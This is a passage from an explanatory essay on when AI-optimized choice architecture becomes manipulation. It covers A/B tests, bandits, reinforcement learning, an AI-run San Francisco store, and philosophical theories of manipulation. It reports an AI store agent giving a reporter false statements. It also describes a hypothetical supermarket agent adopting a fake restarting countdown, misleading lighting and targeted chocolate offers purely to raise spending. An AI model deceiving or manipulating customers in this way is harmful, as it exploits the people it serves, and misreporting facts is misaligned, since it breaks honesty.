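# When AI-optimized choice architecture crosses from influence into manipulation

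## How AI systems came to design the settings in which people choose

Choice architecture is the arrangement of the setting in which people choose, such as the layout of a shop, the order of a menu, the option a form selects in advance, the wording of a button, or the sound and lighting. The term comes from *Nudge*, a 2008 book by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Susser (2019), a philosopher of technology, retells their reasoning in *Invisible Influence*. People make most decisions quickly, using rough mental shortcuts, so they rely on cues from their surroundings, often without realizing it. In a cafeteria, diners are more inclined to take the food at eye level. Some food has to go there, so whoever stocks the shelves influences what diners choose, even without meaning to.

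A nudge is a change in choice architecture intended to steer a choice without removing options or changing prices much. Putting fruit at eye level and cake on the top shelf is a nudge. Thaler and Sunstein wanted nudges to serve the person choosing, but a supermarket that gives the eye-level shelf to its most profitable cereal is nudging too.

Atmospherics is the design of a shop's music, scent, colour, lighting and other sensory features to affect shoppers. For example, a supermarket may put its bakery by the entrance so that people smell bread as they come in. A dark pattern is an interface design that deceives, pressures or obstructs people so that they make choices that serve the operator. For example, a gym app may let people start a membership with one tap but cancel it only by phone on weekday mornings. A recommender system is software that selects and ranks the items each person sees,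 such as the rows of films on a streaming service's home page.

Only the term "dark pattern" defines a design as wrong, so it is little help in judging whether a design is wrong. The same pre-ticked box looks like a helpful nudge when an employer uses it to enrol staff in a pension, and like a dark pattern when an airline uses it to sell insurance.

### The optimization loop

Shopkeepers have always experimented with how they display goods. A grocer moves the olive oil next to the pasta, tracks sales for a week and leaves it there if more oil sells. This is a complete optimization loop, with a set of possible changes (the places where the oil could stand), a measured response (bottles sold), an objective (sell more oil) and an update (leave the oil there or put it back). Software runs the same loop over far more possibilities, with much less human thought in each round. A checkout screen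 with ten adjustable features and three settings for each has 59,049 versions, too many for any design team to look at.

An optimizing agent is an AI system that changes a space or interface in this way, observes how people respond, and adjusts it towards a set goal. The operator is the business or other body that deploys the agent and sets its goal. The objective is the quantity the operator trains or tells the agent to increase, such as sales per visit. Visitors are the people who use the space or interface.

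The score includes only the measured response. Suppose oil sales rise by 3 percent in one branch because shoppers now find the oil faster, and by 3 percent in another because a new label makes the price per litre hard to read. Both changes get the same score. The grocer who thought of both changes would know the difference, but an automated search that finds the label by trial and error leaves no record of why it worked unless the operator measures something besides sales.

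The simplest automated form of the loop is the A/B test. The operator splits visitors at random between two versions of a page and compares an average, such as the share who buy. Because the split is random, a large enough gap between the groups almost certainly comes from the page. By a common rule of thumb, each version needs about 16 × p(1 − p)/d² visitors, where p is the typical share who buy and d is the difference the operator hopes to detect. This assumes the usual 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. A web shop needs about 40,000 visitors per version to tell a purchase rate of 4.0 percent from one of 4.4 percent.

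A standard A/B test shows half the visitors the worse page for as long as it runs. Bandit algorithms, named after one-armed bandit slot machines, reduce this loss by shifting visitors towards the better version as results come in. One popular variant, Thompson sampling, keeps a spread of plausible purchase rates for each version, which narrows as visits accumulate. For every new visitor, the program draws one value at random from each spread and shows the version with the highest draw. It soon stops showing bad versions but still occasionally shows those it has tried little, because their spreads are still wide. A contextual bandit also uses what the operator knows about the visitor and the moment, so it may show one screen to a parent on a phone at six in the evening and another to a pensioner on a laptop at ten in the morning.

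A standard bandit chooses what to show on each visit without accounting for how that choice affects later visits. A reinforcement learner takes a series of actions and is designed to maximize the sum of all the rewards that follow, usually giving distant rewards less weight. Suppose a video feed can show one of two clips. The first holds a viewer for 5 minutes and leaves a 50 percent chance that they return tomorrow. The second holds them for 4 minutes but raises that chance to 70 percent. A bandit rewarded for each minute watched will settle on the first clip. If a return is worth 20 minutes of viewing, a reinforcement learner will settle on the second, because 4 + 0.7 × 20 = 18 beats 5 + 0.5 × 20 = 15.

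The sum is the same whether the second clip was better or left the viewer too anxious to stay away. When an objective counts a person's future state toward the score, a system can raise its score by changing the person. Such an objective creates an incentive to influence people, even if the operator did not intend one.

With language-model agents, by contrast, the operator states the goal in ordinary words and supplies tools such as email, a payment card or access to a website's code. The agent generates its own changes, so there is no fixed list of options to approve in advance. It usually learns from results informally, by reading sales figures and its own notes, and it relies heavily on what its training text contained about how shops sell things.

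| Method | Speed | Personalization | What the operator understands |
|---|---|---|---|
| A/B test | Days or weeks per comparison | None in the basic form; everyone gets the winner | Exactly what changed and how far sales moved, though seldom why |
| Bandit | Adjusts after each visitor or batch | By group or circumstance, in the contextual form | Which version won for whom, until the groups become too many to read |
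| Reinforcement learning | Acts instantly; learns continuously or in training rounds | By each person's history, step by step | The score and samples of behaviour; the learned strategy is a mass of numbers |
| Language-model agent | Minutes per decision; slow to learn from results | Can write for a single person | The reasons the agent gives, which may not be what produced the choice |

Operators freely combine these methods. A language model can write fifty versions of a message and a bandit algorithm can select among them, so the operator may not have read the messages or know why one was selected.

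Personalization is older than the current wave of AI. Susser notes that interfaces that adapt to the user date from the late 1990s. Since then, the amount of data about each person has grown, along with the tools for analysing it. He imagines a cafeteria arranged differently for each person who walks in, and argues that this kind of personalization is already commonplace online. He calls the results "hypernudges", a term he takes from the legal scholar Karen Yeung. One of his examples is the fitness app Garmin Connect. When the app detected that a user had walked less than usual, it showed a graph of the drop beside a list of healthy work habits, and one item on the list was an advertisement for a $40 sleep program.

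### Andon Market

Susser thought in 2019 that a physical cafeteria that rearranged itself for each diner would be hard to build. No shop does quite that yet, but in April 2026 Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents on real-world tasks, opened a boutique in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district and put an AI agent in charge of its choice architecture. The agent, Luna, received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit from the shop, Andon Market, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna chose the products, prices, opening hours and decor, according to blooloop's *Andon Market*, which drew on the company's launch post. It had a corporate credit card, a phone number, email, internet access and a view through the security cameras. It found painters on Yelp, gave them instructions by phone, and hired a contractor to build the furniture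 and install the shelves.

Andon Market's mood is deliberate. Its home page invites people in for a free coffee and adds, "Stay for something you didn't know you needed." *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post in Luna's voice, gives the formula as "High tech infrastructure, slow life aesthetic" and describes dozens of decisions a day, most made without human input.

That account comes from the agent itself, and Luna's statements have been unreliable. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, relaying NBC News, reports that Luna told a reporter that the shop sold tea, which it did not, and that Luna had signed the lease itself. A clerk described a smaller role for Luna in an *IEEE Spectrum* article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). He said it was almost as if he ran the store himself, alongside "an AI that has a checklist".

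The shop has done badly as a business. In September 2026, Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* relayed figures from *Der Spiegel* showing that just under $62,000 of the money was left. Revenue from 800 products was about $25,000, less than the roughly $26,000 cost of the AI computation. The shop was still operating at the start of December. A photograph with KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) shows Luna's counter screen, which lists Claude Fable 5.2 as the current model and has a button reading $26,247.21, which could be the takings so far or the money remaining.

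Luna is also a weak optimizer in the sense of the loop above, because it has little data. When the clerk spoke to *IEEE Spectrum* about an hour into a shift, two customers had come in and neither had bought anything. At that rate, over eight-hour days, the store would need more than 13 years to get the 80,000 visitors required for the web shop's A/B test. The profit goal is not firm either. "We're not pushing sales," the store lead says in Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, adding that the shop's backers would cover rent and operations for three years.

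None of this coverage shows Luna manipulating a shopper. The most relevant episode is its initial plan to have no price tags and have customers pick up a telephone to ask it for each price. The human staff overrode the instruction and labelled the goods, though Luna still set the prices. Schäfer attributes the plan to unfamiliarity with what customers expect, which seems the more likely explanation. Still, a shop without price tags makes comparison harder and would allow a different price for every caller. An agent can arrive at such a design through inexperience or imitation, or because it raises profit, but customers see no prices on the shelf in any of these cases.

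During the Axios visit, Luna also picked up a conversation in the shop and posted an enthusiastic note on its touchscreen that a reporter was present. "So it's listening to us," said the customer who had been talking. The customer responses that a shop agent measures can evidently include what people say to each other in the aisles, which a till does not record.

Andon Labs expects such agents to spread. In September it opened a waitlist for Pion, a version of its platform that lets others hand a business to AI agents, Slashdot reported. In *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, Lichtenberg (2026) wrote that Lukas Petersson, the company's co-founder, guessed a business like Walmart was perhaps two years from running this way. Petersson has a product to sell, and he conceded in the same interview that the agents do best in the simplest businesses. But a large retailer would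 have enough visitors for an agent to learn from, which is what Luna most lacks.

### A supermarket run for spending per visit

Suppose a chain installs an optimizing agent in an ordinary supermarket with 20,000 visits a week. The agent controls the music, the lighting, the order of products on the shelves and the checkout screen of the shop's app. Night staff move the goods as it directs. It has access to till receipts, app users' purchase histories and data on how long people stay. Its reward is average spending per visit, and the chain gives it no other instruction.

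After six months spending per visit has risen by 6 percent, and a manager opens the log of changes that the agent has kept because they paid:

- It plays slower music on weekday evenings.
- It lights the fruit and meat with a warmer tint, under which they look fresher than they will at home.
- It has moved the pasta sauce next to the pasta, and the milk and the eggs to opposite ends of the shop.
- The app's checkout screen shows a five-minute countdown on a discount. When the countdown ends it starts again, at the same price.
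- Some customers' histories show that they buy sweets late in the evening, often after several weeks without any. These customers, and only these, see a one-tap offer of chocolate just before they pay.

No one at the chain proposed any of this, and the log records no reason for any entry beyond the rise in spending. The countdown seems easy to call manipulation because it tells people something false. The sauce seems easy to accept because, although it makes people spend more, most of them would be glad of it. The music doesn't deceive shoppers or stop them from leaving, but hardly anyone will notice it, and those it affects would probably give some other reason for buying more. Everything on the screen about the chocolate is true and the customer can easily decline, but people are uneasy about whom the agent picked for the offer and when.

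The manager needs a test for deciding which of these changes are manipulation, one that will also work on the changes the agent tries next week.

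## Views that judge an influence by what it does to a person's thinking

Many philosophers would tell the manager to start with what each change does to the shopper's thinking. Some ask whether the shopper could notice the influence, some whether it leaves them with a false belief or another kind of mistake, and some whether it makes refusing too hard. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, last revised March 2026) groups most theories in roughly this way. It also separates the question of which influences are manipulative from the question of when manipulation is wrong. A doctor who manipulates a frightened patient into life-saving treatment may be doing the right thing. So if a change is manipulative, that counts against it but doesn't settle whether the chain must drop it.

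The slow music on weekday evenings and the countdown that restarts at the same price, both from the agent's log, are good tests. Suppose that a week later the agent tries a third change, a pre-ticked box on the app's checkout screen that adds a $2 recipe magazine to the order. The label is accurate and one tap removes the tick.

### Covert influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives the best-known account of manipulation as covert influence. It defines manipulation as influence that the person is unaware of, or that the influencer has made hard to notice by undercutting assumptions people can usually rely on. Their companion article, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, adds that the person could not easily detect the influence even if they tried to work out what was affecting them. The influencer must intend to hide the influence. Manipulators usually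 do this by exploiting a vulnerability, such as a common bias or a worry about money, and they do better when they can target a particular person's weak spot, but only the hiding is strictly necessary.

Susser and colleagues argue that autonomy requires both the ability to deliberate competently and the ability to endorse one's reasons as one's own, and that hidden influence damages both. Nobody decides free of influence, but a woman who knows that her friend wants her to stay for another drink can weigh that fact, discount it or resent it, and whatever she then does is her decision. She can't do this with an influence she is unaware of, yet it still steers her, and when she later explains her choice she gives reasons that did not produce it. They argue that even coercion differs in this respect, because someone who acts with a gun to their head knows exactly why they are acting.

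They illustrate the view with two stories about a martini lover who ought not to drink. In one, friends parade fine martinis in front of him until he gives in. He knows what they are doing, so they have tempted him without manipulating him. In the other, friends who know that he worries about his weight post articles about the calories in alcohol where he is likely to see them, and he stays sober. These friends have manipulated him, even though he makes the choice he considers better. So on this view an influence can be manipulative without harming anyone or making anyone less rational.

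The account also explains the unease about the late-evening chocolate offer. Susser and colleagues discuss a leaked Facebook document about detecting when teenagers feel worthless or insecure. They argue that if Facebook let advertisers act on this, which it denies, it would be manipulation "beyond any doubt", because few teenagers would know why they were seeing that advertisement at that moment. The supermarket's customers likewise can't see that they got the offer because of their purchase history.

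Guilt trips and nagging are harder to explain on this view. In *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, Barnhill describes Janice, who has booked a holiday in Brazil. Her father thinks she should save the money. All weekend he tells her that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. Janice may see what he is doing and how, and it works anyway. Most people would still call it manipulation. The same goes for a teenager who asks for a new phone forty times.

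Susser and colleagues have two replies. The first is that if Janice can't resist the guilt, her father has coerced her, and if she can, she has merely acted on a bad reason. These two options don't seem to cover every case. The fortieth request for a phone makes refusal more tiring without giving the parent a new argument or making refusal impossible, and neither option describes that well. The second reply, in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, is that open guilt trips are usually failed attempts at hidden ones. That may be true of some fathers, but the teenager never tried to hide anything.

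The view has the same difficulty with visible pressure on a screen. Uber's app has told drivers who were trying to log off that they were, say, $10 short of a round figure, and it has lined up their next ride before the current one ended. Susser and colleagues do not count the messages as manipulation, and they do not think the queueing is clearly manipulation either, because drivers can see what is happening. They would worry if the app secretly timed the messages to drivers' bills. They call Uber's demand maps manipulative because the maps mixed current demand with predictions, which misled drivers about where they could earn money.

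On the covert-influence view, a countdown on a discount that really ends after five minutes is open pressure, and the supermarket's countdown is manipulation only because it restarts. But both may hurry a shopper in the same way, so someone who thinks the hurrying itself is the problem will find this view too lenient.

It is also hard to say what must be in the open for an influence not to count as hidden. Sunstein, who co-wrote *Nudge*, raised this problem by asking whether a government that requires frightening pictures on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues answer that it need not, because smokers can guess roughly why the pictures are there. The influence would be hidden if the alcohol industry had bribed officials to print the pictures so that smokers would take up drinking instead.

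This is a sensible answer, but it makes the verdict on slow music depend on what shoppers assume. Nothing important is hidden from a shopper who assumes that supermarkets choose music to make people stay and spend, even if she has never heard of research on tempo, but the purpose is hidden from one who assumes that the staff like ballads. Susser and colleagues' closest example points towards manipulation. They call placing healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria "plausibly manipulative", because it is meant to work outside awareness and relies on a bias. Yet many diners could guess why the fruit is at the front about as easily as smokers can guess the purpose of the pictures.

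The philosopher Alan Strudler, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, offers a sharper test. He says manipulation changes behaviour through a chain of events that works "only because the person is unaware of that chain". Applying this test requires an experiment with disclosure. The manager could put up a sign at the entrance saying that the evening music is slow because slow music makes people buy more. If shoppers who have read the sign buy as much as before, the music's effect didn't depend on their ignorance.

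### Hidden intentions

Some philosophers reply that the influencer in the guilt-trip cases hides their purpose, even when the influence itself is in plain view. Radim Belohrad holds that a manipulator "always projects intentions that differ from her real intentions". Gregory Whitfield's condition is slightly weaker, requiring only that the manipulator use methods that obscure the intention and make it deniable. Janice's father fits both descriptions, since he talks about danger when his objection is the cost.

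The countdown also fits, because it presents the deadline as a fact about the offer when its function is to hurry people. A shopper may also infer from the ticked box that the shop thinks most customers want the magazine, but the agent ticked it because that raised spending.

But the teenager's purpose and method are both plain. Noggle doubts that a person must be able to deny what they want for their nagging to work or to count as manipulation. In an older example from the philosopher Joel Rudinow, which Barnhill retells, a wife sets out to seduce her husband as he leaves for his weekly poker game. He accuses her of trying to manipulate him into staying at home, and she cheerfully admits it. Rudinow and Barnhill both think she is still manipulating him.

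A view that counts every unspoken motive as manipulation would also be too broad, because it would cover almost every conversation. Cohen (2025) points out in *An Elusive Concept* that people routinely keep their intentions to themselves without deceiving anyone, since no general rule requires them to disclose their aims. A waiter who recommends the fish, for example, may be thinking of his tip.

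It is also unclear whose intention the supermarket could be hiding. Every shopper knows the chain wants people to spend more, and nobody there proposed the countdown. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024) gives the example of an A/B test that automatically picks and installs the winning design, so a designer who only wanted a good page can end up running an exploitative one. Susser and colleagues face this problem too, since they require the influence to be intentionally hidden. One response is to hold the operator responsible for its agent's changes as if it had made them itself. Another, taken by the philosopher Michael Klenk, is to ask how carelessly someone chose the method instead of looking for a bad intention.

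### Damaged reasoning

Noggle's own theory began in a 1996 paper as a generalization of lying. A liar tries to give someone a false belief, and Noggle argued that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them. Beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and emotions should suit the situation. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago leads Othello to believe falsehoods about Desdemona, fixate on trivial evidence and feel unwarranted jealousy. A faulty mental state is a false belief, misplaced attention, an unfitting emotion or a similar error that an influence brings about.

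This theory is most appealing when compared with a cruder one, on which any influence that works other than by giving reasons is manipulative. Moti Gorin comes close to the cruder view. Cohen quotes his definition, one clause of which covers any deliberate use of means that "do not reliably track reasons". Gorin's examples include powerful defaults and background music known to affect people, so the music and the ticked box would both count as manipulation. But Cohen objects that a friendly pat on a discouraged colleague's shoulder would count too. People smile at the clerk and dress up for job interviews to influence others without argument, and in most cases nobody minds.

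Noggle can allow for this because he judges an influence by its effect on a person's thinking. A vivid description of a famine that makes someone as sad as the facts deserve improves their grasp of the situation, even though it works on their feelings. The supermarket's soft, comfortable light likewise needn't mislead anyone, but the warm tint over the meat gives shoppers a false belief about the product by making it look fresher than it will at home.

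Barnhill, who starts from Noggle's account, gives two cases that help with the music. Someone selling a house bakes cookies before a viewing because the smell makes buyers more eager to buy. A bakery puts its fresh cookies by an open window for the same reason. She counts the first as manipulation and the second as innocent. A smell that lasts one afternoon is a poor reason to buy a house but a good reason to buy a cookie.

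Slow music could resemble either case, depending on how it works. If people stroll instead of rushing, pass more shelves and remember that they are out of rice, their reasoning is sound. If they lose track of time and miss a bus, the music has given them a false belief about how long they have been there. The music could also put them in a pleasant mood that makes an overpriced cheese seem worth the money, as the cookies did for the house. The manager can't tell from the rise in spending alone which of these happened.

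Cohen attacks the theory with counterexamples in both directions. Dressing well for an interview puts the interviewer in a slightly faulty state, because one day's clothes can't justify the impression they create, yet Noggle hesitates to call it manipulation. Noggle does count placing cafeteria food at eye level as manipulation, because diners respond to a feature unrelated to the food's merits. Cohen sees no greater lapse in the cafeteria than in the interview. He also argues that a person with a short lunch break who takes the decent salad in front of her is being sensible, because people have limited attention and must rely on what is in view.

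Cohen describes people who are manipulated without any fault in their thinking. Daphne wants Gabby to choose option D over option A, and Gabby has no preference between them. Daphne first gives her good reasons to choose B. Once Gabby is used to B, Daphne gives her good reasons to move to C, and then to D. Gabby makes no mistake at any step and is content at the end, but Daphne has still manipulated her. A reinforcement learner that plans a sequence of screens could steer a shopper the same way. The case damages Noggle's version of the mental-state view more than it damages mental-state views in general, because Gabby seems manipulated largely because she never learns of the plan, as Susser and colleagues would have predicted.

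#### Whose standard decides

Calling a mental state faulty requires a standard, and philosophers disagree about whose standard to use. In the 1996 paper, Noggle used the influencer's standard, on which manipulators try to move people away from what the manipulators themselves regard as ideal. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, treats this as the most significant account of its type. Noggle's account keeps the parallel with lying, because someone who sincerely passes on a falsehood isn't a liar. By the same logic, a preacher who terrifies a congregation with a hell he believes in isn't manipulating them.

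That standard can't be applied to the simpler kind of optimizing agent. A bandit algorithm has no opinion about how urgent a discount should feel, so it can't be trying to make people feel more urgency than it thinks is appropriate. The chain could supply a standard, but in the example it has asked only for higher spending.

Other philosophers prefer an objective standard, which depends on whether the belief is actually false or the emotion actually out of place. This works well for the countdown, because anyone can check whether the offer ended, but badly for the chocolate, because someone would have to decide how much a tired person ought to want sweets at nine in the evening. Many people would not want a supermarket or a regulator to make that decision.

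Barnhill adds a condition about self-interest. In her draft definition, manipulation makes someone fall short of the manipulator's ideals in ways that are typically against the influenced person's interests, or likely to be in the circumstances. The condition is meant to exclude cases such as an adviser who tells a president that starting a war will win him re-election. The adviser encourages a moral failing, excessive self-interest, but this looks more like bad advice than manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a 2014 version that drops the reference to the manipulator's ideals, and reports that Barnhill thinks ordinary usage is inconsistent about whose standard applies.

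Another possible standard is the person's own. The philosopher Allen Wood, whom Susser and colleagues quote, describes manipulation as disrupting the ways of choosing that people would endorse if they thought about them clearly and without error. This standard has a practical advantage for a shop, because the operator can ask customers. If a customer judges the magazine after reflection, with the relevant facts and without pressure, no one else has to decide how much she ought to like recipes.

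#### Interference with reasons, and too little reflection

Massimo Renzo's 2025 account locates the fault in the person's effort to act on good reasons, rather than in particular mental states. He writes that manipulators intentionally interfere with that effort so that it falls short. They use the person's powers of reasoning to get the result they want, rather than bypassing them. People can fall short by doing something they have no good reason to do, or by doing the right thing for the wrong reason. The ticked box can cause the second kind of failure. Suppose a keen cook keeps the magazine because she takes the tick for a recommendation. She would have wanted the magazine anyway, but she has bought it for a reason the shop made up.

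The standard problem returns here in a new form, because there are several kinds of reasons. A shopper may have a financial reason to skip the cheese and a social reason to buy it for guests, and what she herself considers a reason may differ from both. Renzo's account will be hard to apply to a case as mild as the music until it is clear which of these reasons count.

Sunstein's test can count an influence as manipulative even if nobody ends up with a false belief. In the definition that Cohen quotes, an influence is more manipulative the further it falls short of "sufficiently" engaging people's ability to reflect and deliberate. A ticked box beside the magazine sells it to shoppers who never made the decision that an empty box would have required. That seems a fair description of what is wrong with the ticked box.

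The shop might answer that the box has to start either ticked or empty, just as the evening has to have either music or silence. Noggle has a good reply to this sort of argument, using the example of a crowded train. Passengers can't avoid bumping into one another, but that doesn't permit Jones to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. Similarly, the shop may be unable to avoid some influence but still able to avoid a particular, deliberate use of it.

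The weak point in Sunstein's definition is the word "sufficiently". Few people reflect at length before buying a pint of milk, and they wouldn't want a shop to make them. Cohen argues that the threshold comes from prevailing norms, which no definition can spell out. Susser and colleagues raise a different problem. Sunstein allows that manipulating a kidnapper to free a hostage might be justified. But if "sufficient" means as much engagement as the influencer owed, then the kidnapper got enough, and the definition implies that he wasn't manipulated. In his 2025 book *Manipulation*, Sunstein offers two quite different accounts and doubts that any single definition covers everything. He also says that a manipulative act can be good, so he presumably doesn't want "sufficient" to mean "justified".

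### Pressure

A gym member who can cancel only by phone on weekday mornings may know that she wants to leave and how to do it, and may guess why the gym made it awkward. If this is manipulation, it can't be because anyone fooled her. Sunstein calls this "sludge", meaning deliberate efforts to make an action harder than it needs to be.

In some of the earliest philosophical work on manipulation, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a doctor who lets a patient see that the doctor will be upset if the patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best course, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. This goes beyond persuasion but isn't coercion, because the patient could still refuse, though doing so would be awkward and difficult. Joel Feinberg placed manipulation on a similar scale of force, which runs from simple requests to compulsion.

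Trickery changes what people think of their options, while pressure makes it harder to say no. The account therefore covers the counterexamples to the covert-influence view. The teenager makes refusal tiring, and Janice's father makes it painful. Most of its supporters claim only that pressure is one way to manipulate.

Strong pressure that falls short of coercion may not be manipulation. Barnhill imagines two strangers who grab the same coat at a clearance sale. One glares and says, "Let it go, or you'll be sorry!" The other doesn't expect violence but lets go anyway. Barnhill doesn't think this is manipulation. She cites the political theorist Robert Goodin's idea that manipulators undermine resistance, while bullies overcome it.

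The account also needs a baseline for measuring what a person loses by refusing. A shopper who turns down a genuine discount gives up a saving but is no worse off than if the shop had offered nothing, so hardly anyone would call an ordinary discount manipulation. An extra screen urging the shopper to reconsider after every "no" does make them worse off, if only by a few seconds. A deadline added to a real discount is harder to classify. The shopper still loses nothing compared with no offer, but has less time to think than the shop could easily have given.

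#### Noggle's attempt to unite trickery and pressure

Noggle's *Manipulation* (2025) tries to explain why one word covers both Iago's deceptions and a teenager's whining. He argues that all ordinary manipulation works by inducing a mistake. In trickery, the mistake is a faulty mental state. In pressure, it is an akratic choice, one made against the person's own better judgment through weakness of will. For example, a parent worn down by repeated requests may buy a teenager a phone while still believing it is a bad idea. Nothing is wrong with the parent's beliefs, but the parent fails to act on them.

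This theory would help with temptation as well as nagging. Customers who get the chocolate offer have often gone weeks without buying sweets, and some have presumably decided to stop. If the offer works by getting them to act against that decision, Noggle can count it as manipulation even if the app tells them exactly why they are seeing it. Susser and colleagues could no longer object once the targeting was disclosed.

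But the theory depends on the claim that manipulative pressure always works through weakness of will. In his own encyclopedia entry, Noggle leaves open whether this claim will prove convincing, and refers to Cohen's book. One of Cohen's cases against the earlier theory shows the reason for doubt. A beggar follows a family until they enter an expensive chocolate shop, and approaches the father just as his hand is in his pocket and his children are watching. The father gives, though he would have walked past in the street a minute earlier, because refusing now would embarrass him. Yet he also believes in giving and wants to set an example, so he acts in line with his own values. The beggar has skilfully manoeuvred him into giving, but it is hard to identify a mistake in the father's thinking.

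Obstruction can also change what a person does without impairing her thinking. Suppose a subscription will renew once more, for $8, and then end. Cancelling early takes a 40-minute phone call. The customer values her time at $15 an hour, so the call would cost her $10, and she lets the subscription renew. She has no false belief or weakness of will, and she has done the sum correctly, but the company has made $8 by keeping the call long.

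Noggle could reply that this is a different wrong, closer to charging an unfair toll than to manipulation. That may be right about the word "manipulation", but his theory would then leave out much deliberate obstruction, and the manager would need a separate rule for it. The debate continues. In *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert*, De Marco and Davies announced an exchange between Noggle and Cohen for September 2026 and comments from four other philosophers for March 2027.

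### The verdicts on the music, the box and the countdown

Most of these definitions require an intention. If the chain answers for its agent's changes as though it had made them itself, the views give roughly these results:

| View | Slow music | Pre-ticked box | False countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert influence (Susser and colleagues) | Probably manipulative, unless shoppers can guess why it plays | Manipulative if the design makes it easy to miss; otherwise probably not | Manipulative, because the restart is hidden |
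| Hidden intention (Belohrad, Whitfield) | Probably not, since everyone knows that shops want sales | Manipulative if it poses as a recommendation | Manipulative |
| Faulty mental states or reasons (Noggle, Barnhill, Renzo) | Only if it distorts judgment, for example of time or value | Manipulative towards those who miss or misread it | Manipulative: a false belief and needless hurry |
| Too little reflection (Sunstein) | Slightly, if at all | Manipulative to a fair degree | Strongly manipulative |
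| Pressure | Not manipulative | Not manipulative while one tap removes it | Manipulative, though the threatened loss is unreal |
| Induced mistake (Noggle 2025) | As for faulty mental states | As for faulty mental states, plus those who keep it against their better judgment | Manipulative |

The views that agree about the countdown could disagree if the chain made the discount really end after five minutes. Susser and colleagues would have no remaining objection, because the customer's belief would be true and nothing would be hidden. Noggle's answer would depend on whether the hurry is out of proportion to the saving, or leads people to buy against their better judgment. Someone who objects to pressure would still ask why the offer has to expire in five minutes.

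The views also call for different remedies for the music. A sign at the entrance could fully satisfy Susser and colleagues. But it wouldn't help a shopper if the good mood from the music still made the cheese seem worth the price. If the music has no such effect on anyone, Noggle and Barnhill would see no need for a sign.

In the case of the ticked box, the views disagree mostly about individual shoppers. Suppose 3 percent of customers buy the magazine when the box starts empty and 30 percent when it starts ticked. The tick accounts for 27 extra sales in every 100 orders. Some of those buyers never saw the box, and every view except the pressure account gives grounds to object to how they were influenced. Others took the tick for a recommendation, which matters to Belohrad, Noggle and Renzo but less clearly to Susser and colleagues. Others saw the box and didn't want the magazine, but didn't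 make the effort to untick it. A few were glad to learn that the shop had a magazine. The agent's log shows the 27 extra sales but not how many buyers belong in each group.

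## The view that judges an influence by how it was chosen

The agent's log can't show what shoppers were thinking, but it does show that the agent kept each change because spending went up. Michael Klenk thinks this reason is what matters. In *(Online) Manipulation* (2021), he says that people act manipulatively when they aim to get someone to do, think or feel something and disregard whether their method reveals to that person any reasons there may be for it. The manipulator thinks, roughly and not necessarily consciously, "I want you to do this, and I would have picked this method even if it had shown you no reason to."

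A car salesman may sincerely believe that a customer needs a bigger car. On this view, he still manipulates her if he sells it by asking what her colleagues will think when they see her in it, and he chose that question only because it works. It is manipulation because he does not care whether the question shows her her reasons for buying the car.

Klenk first called this attitude "carelessness". In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) explains that he switched to "indifference" because "careless" suggested laziness, and many manipulators plan meticulously. In Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation*, a method reveals reasons if it makes people more likely to act on good reasons because they recognize them. On his account, pictures and displays of emotion can do this as well as arguments can, as when a passenger shrieks because a lorry is coming.

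The test focuses on the influencer because Klenk thinks the covert-influence view focuses too much on the victim. On that view, a salesman's patter stops being manipulation as soon as the customer sees through it. Klenk worries that governments following this view would teach people to spot tricks instead of restraining those who use them, because teaching is politically easier.

### Tracking reasons, and recklessness

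In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (2014), Moti Gorin argues that someone can manipulate another person using only good reasons or sound arguments. In his example, James will inherit money when his cousin Jacques dies. Jacques is convinced that life would not be worth living without God. James finds the best arguments against God's existence and presents them to Jacques, who reflects calmly and then kills himself. James hasn't lied to him, hurried him or exploited a bias.

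Gorin's idea that manipulation fails to track reasons fits this case. An adviser who tracks reasons would give different advice if the facts were different, whereas James would have argued for anything that led to the money. Klenk's condition is narrower because it concerns only the choice of method. Klenk considers also requiring the influencer to care whether the result is reasonable for the other person, but rejects this as too strict. A marketer whose poster accurately describes the benefits of a new medicine needn't care about the goals of everyone who walks past.

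Marcia Baron reaches a similar position by asking about the manipulator's mens rea, the legal term for a guilty state of mind. Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken and colleagues quote her in "Manipulative machines", a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022). On her account, the manipulator intends to get the other person to do something and pursues this with "insufficient concern about the other" as an agent, but need not intend to manipulate anyone. This resembles recklessness, in that a driver who speeds past a school can be reckless without wanting to hit a child.

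### A search that leaves reasons out

An optimizing agent rewarded only for spending fits Klenk's description almost by definition. For each possible change *m*, let R(*m*) be the spending per visit that the agent expects if it makes the change, and let I(*m*) be how much the change helps shoppers see their reasons for or against buying. Apart from occasional experiments, the agent picks the change with the highest R(*m*). This rule does not use I(*m*), just as the grocer's sales figures did not distinguish the easier-to-find olive oil from the confusing label.

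Informative changes will often be chosen anyway, since shoppers buy more when they can find things, but they are chosen only because they increase sales. Klenk borrows Gorin's example of a politician who gives voters rational arguments only because she thinks they are the most effective tactic. She would use another tactic if it worked better, so Klenk counts her as a manipulator even when she argues well. He says much the same of YouTube's "watch next" algorithm, which selects videos to meet its goal without checking whether an extremist video gives the viewer a reason to watch it.

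### The same shelf, chosen twice

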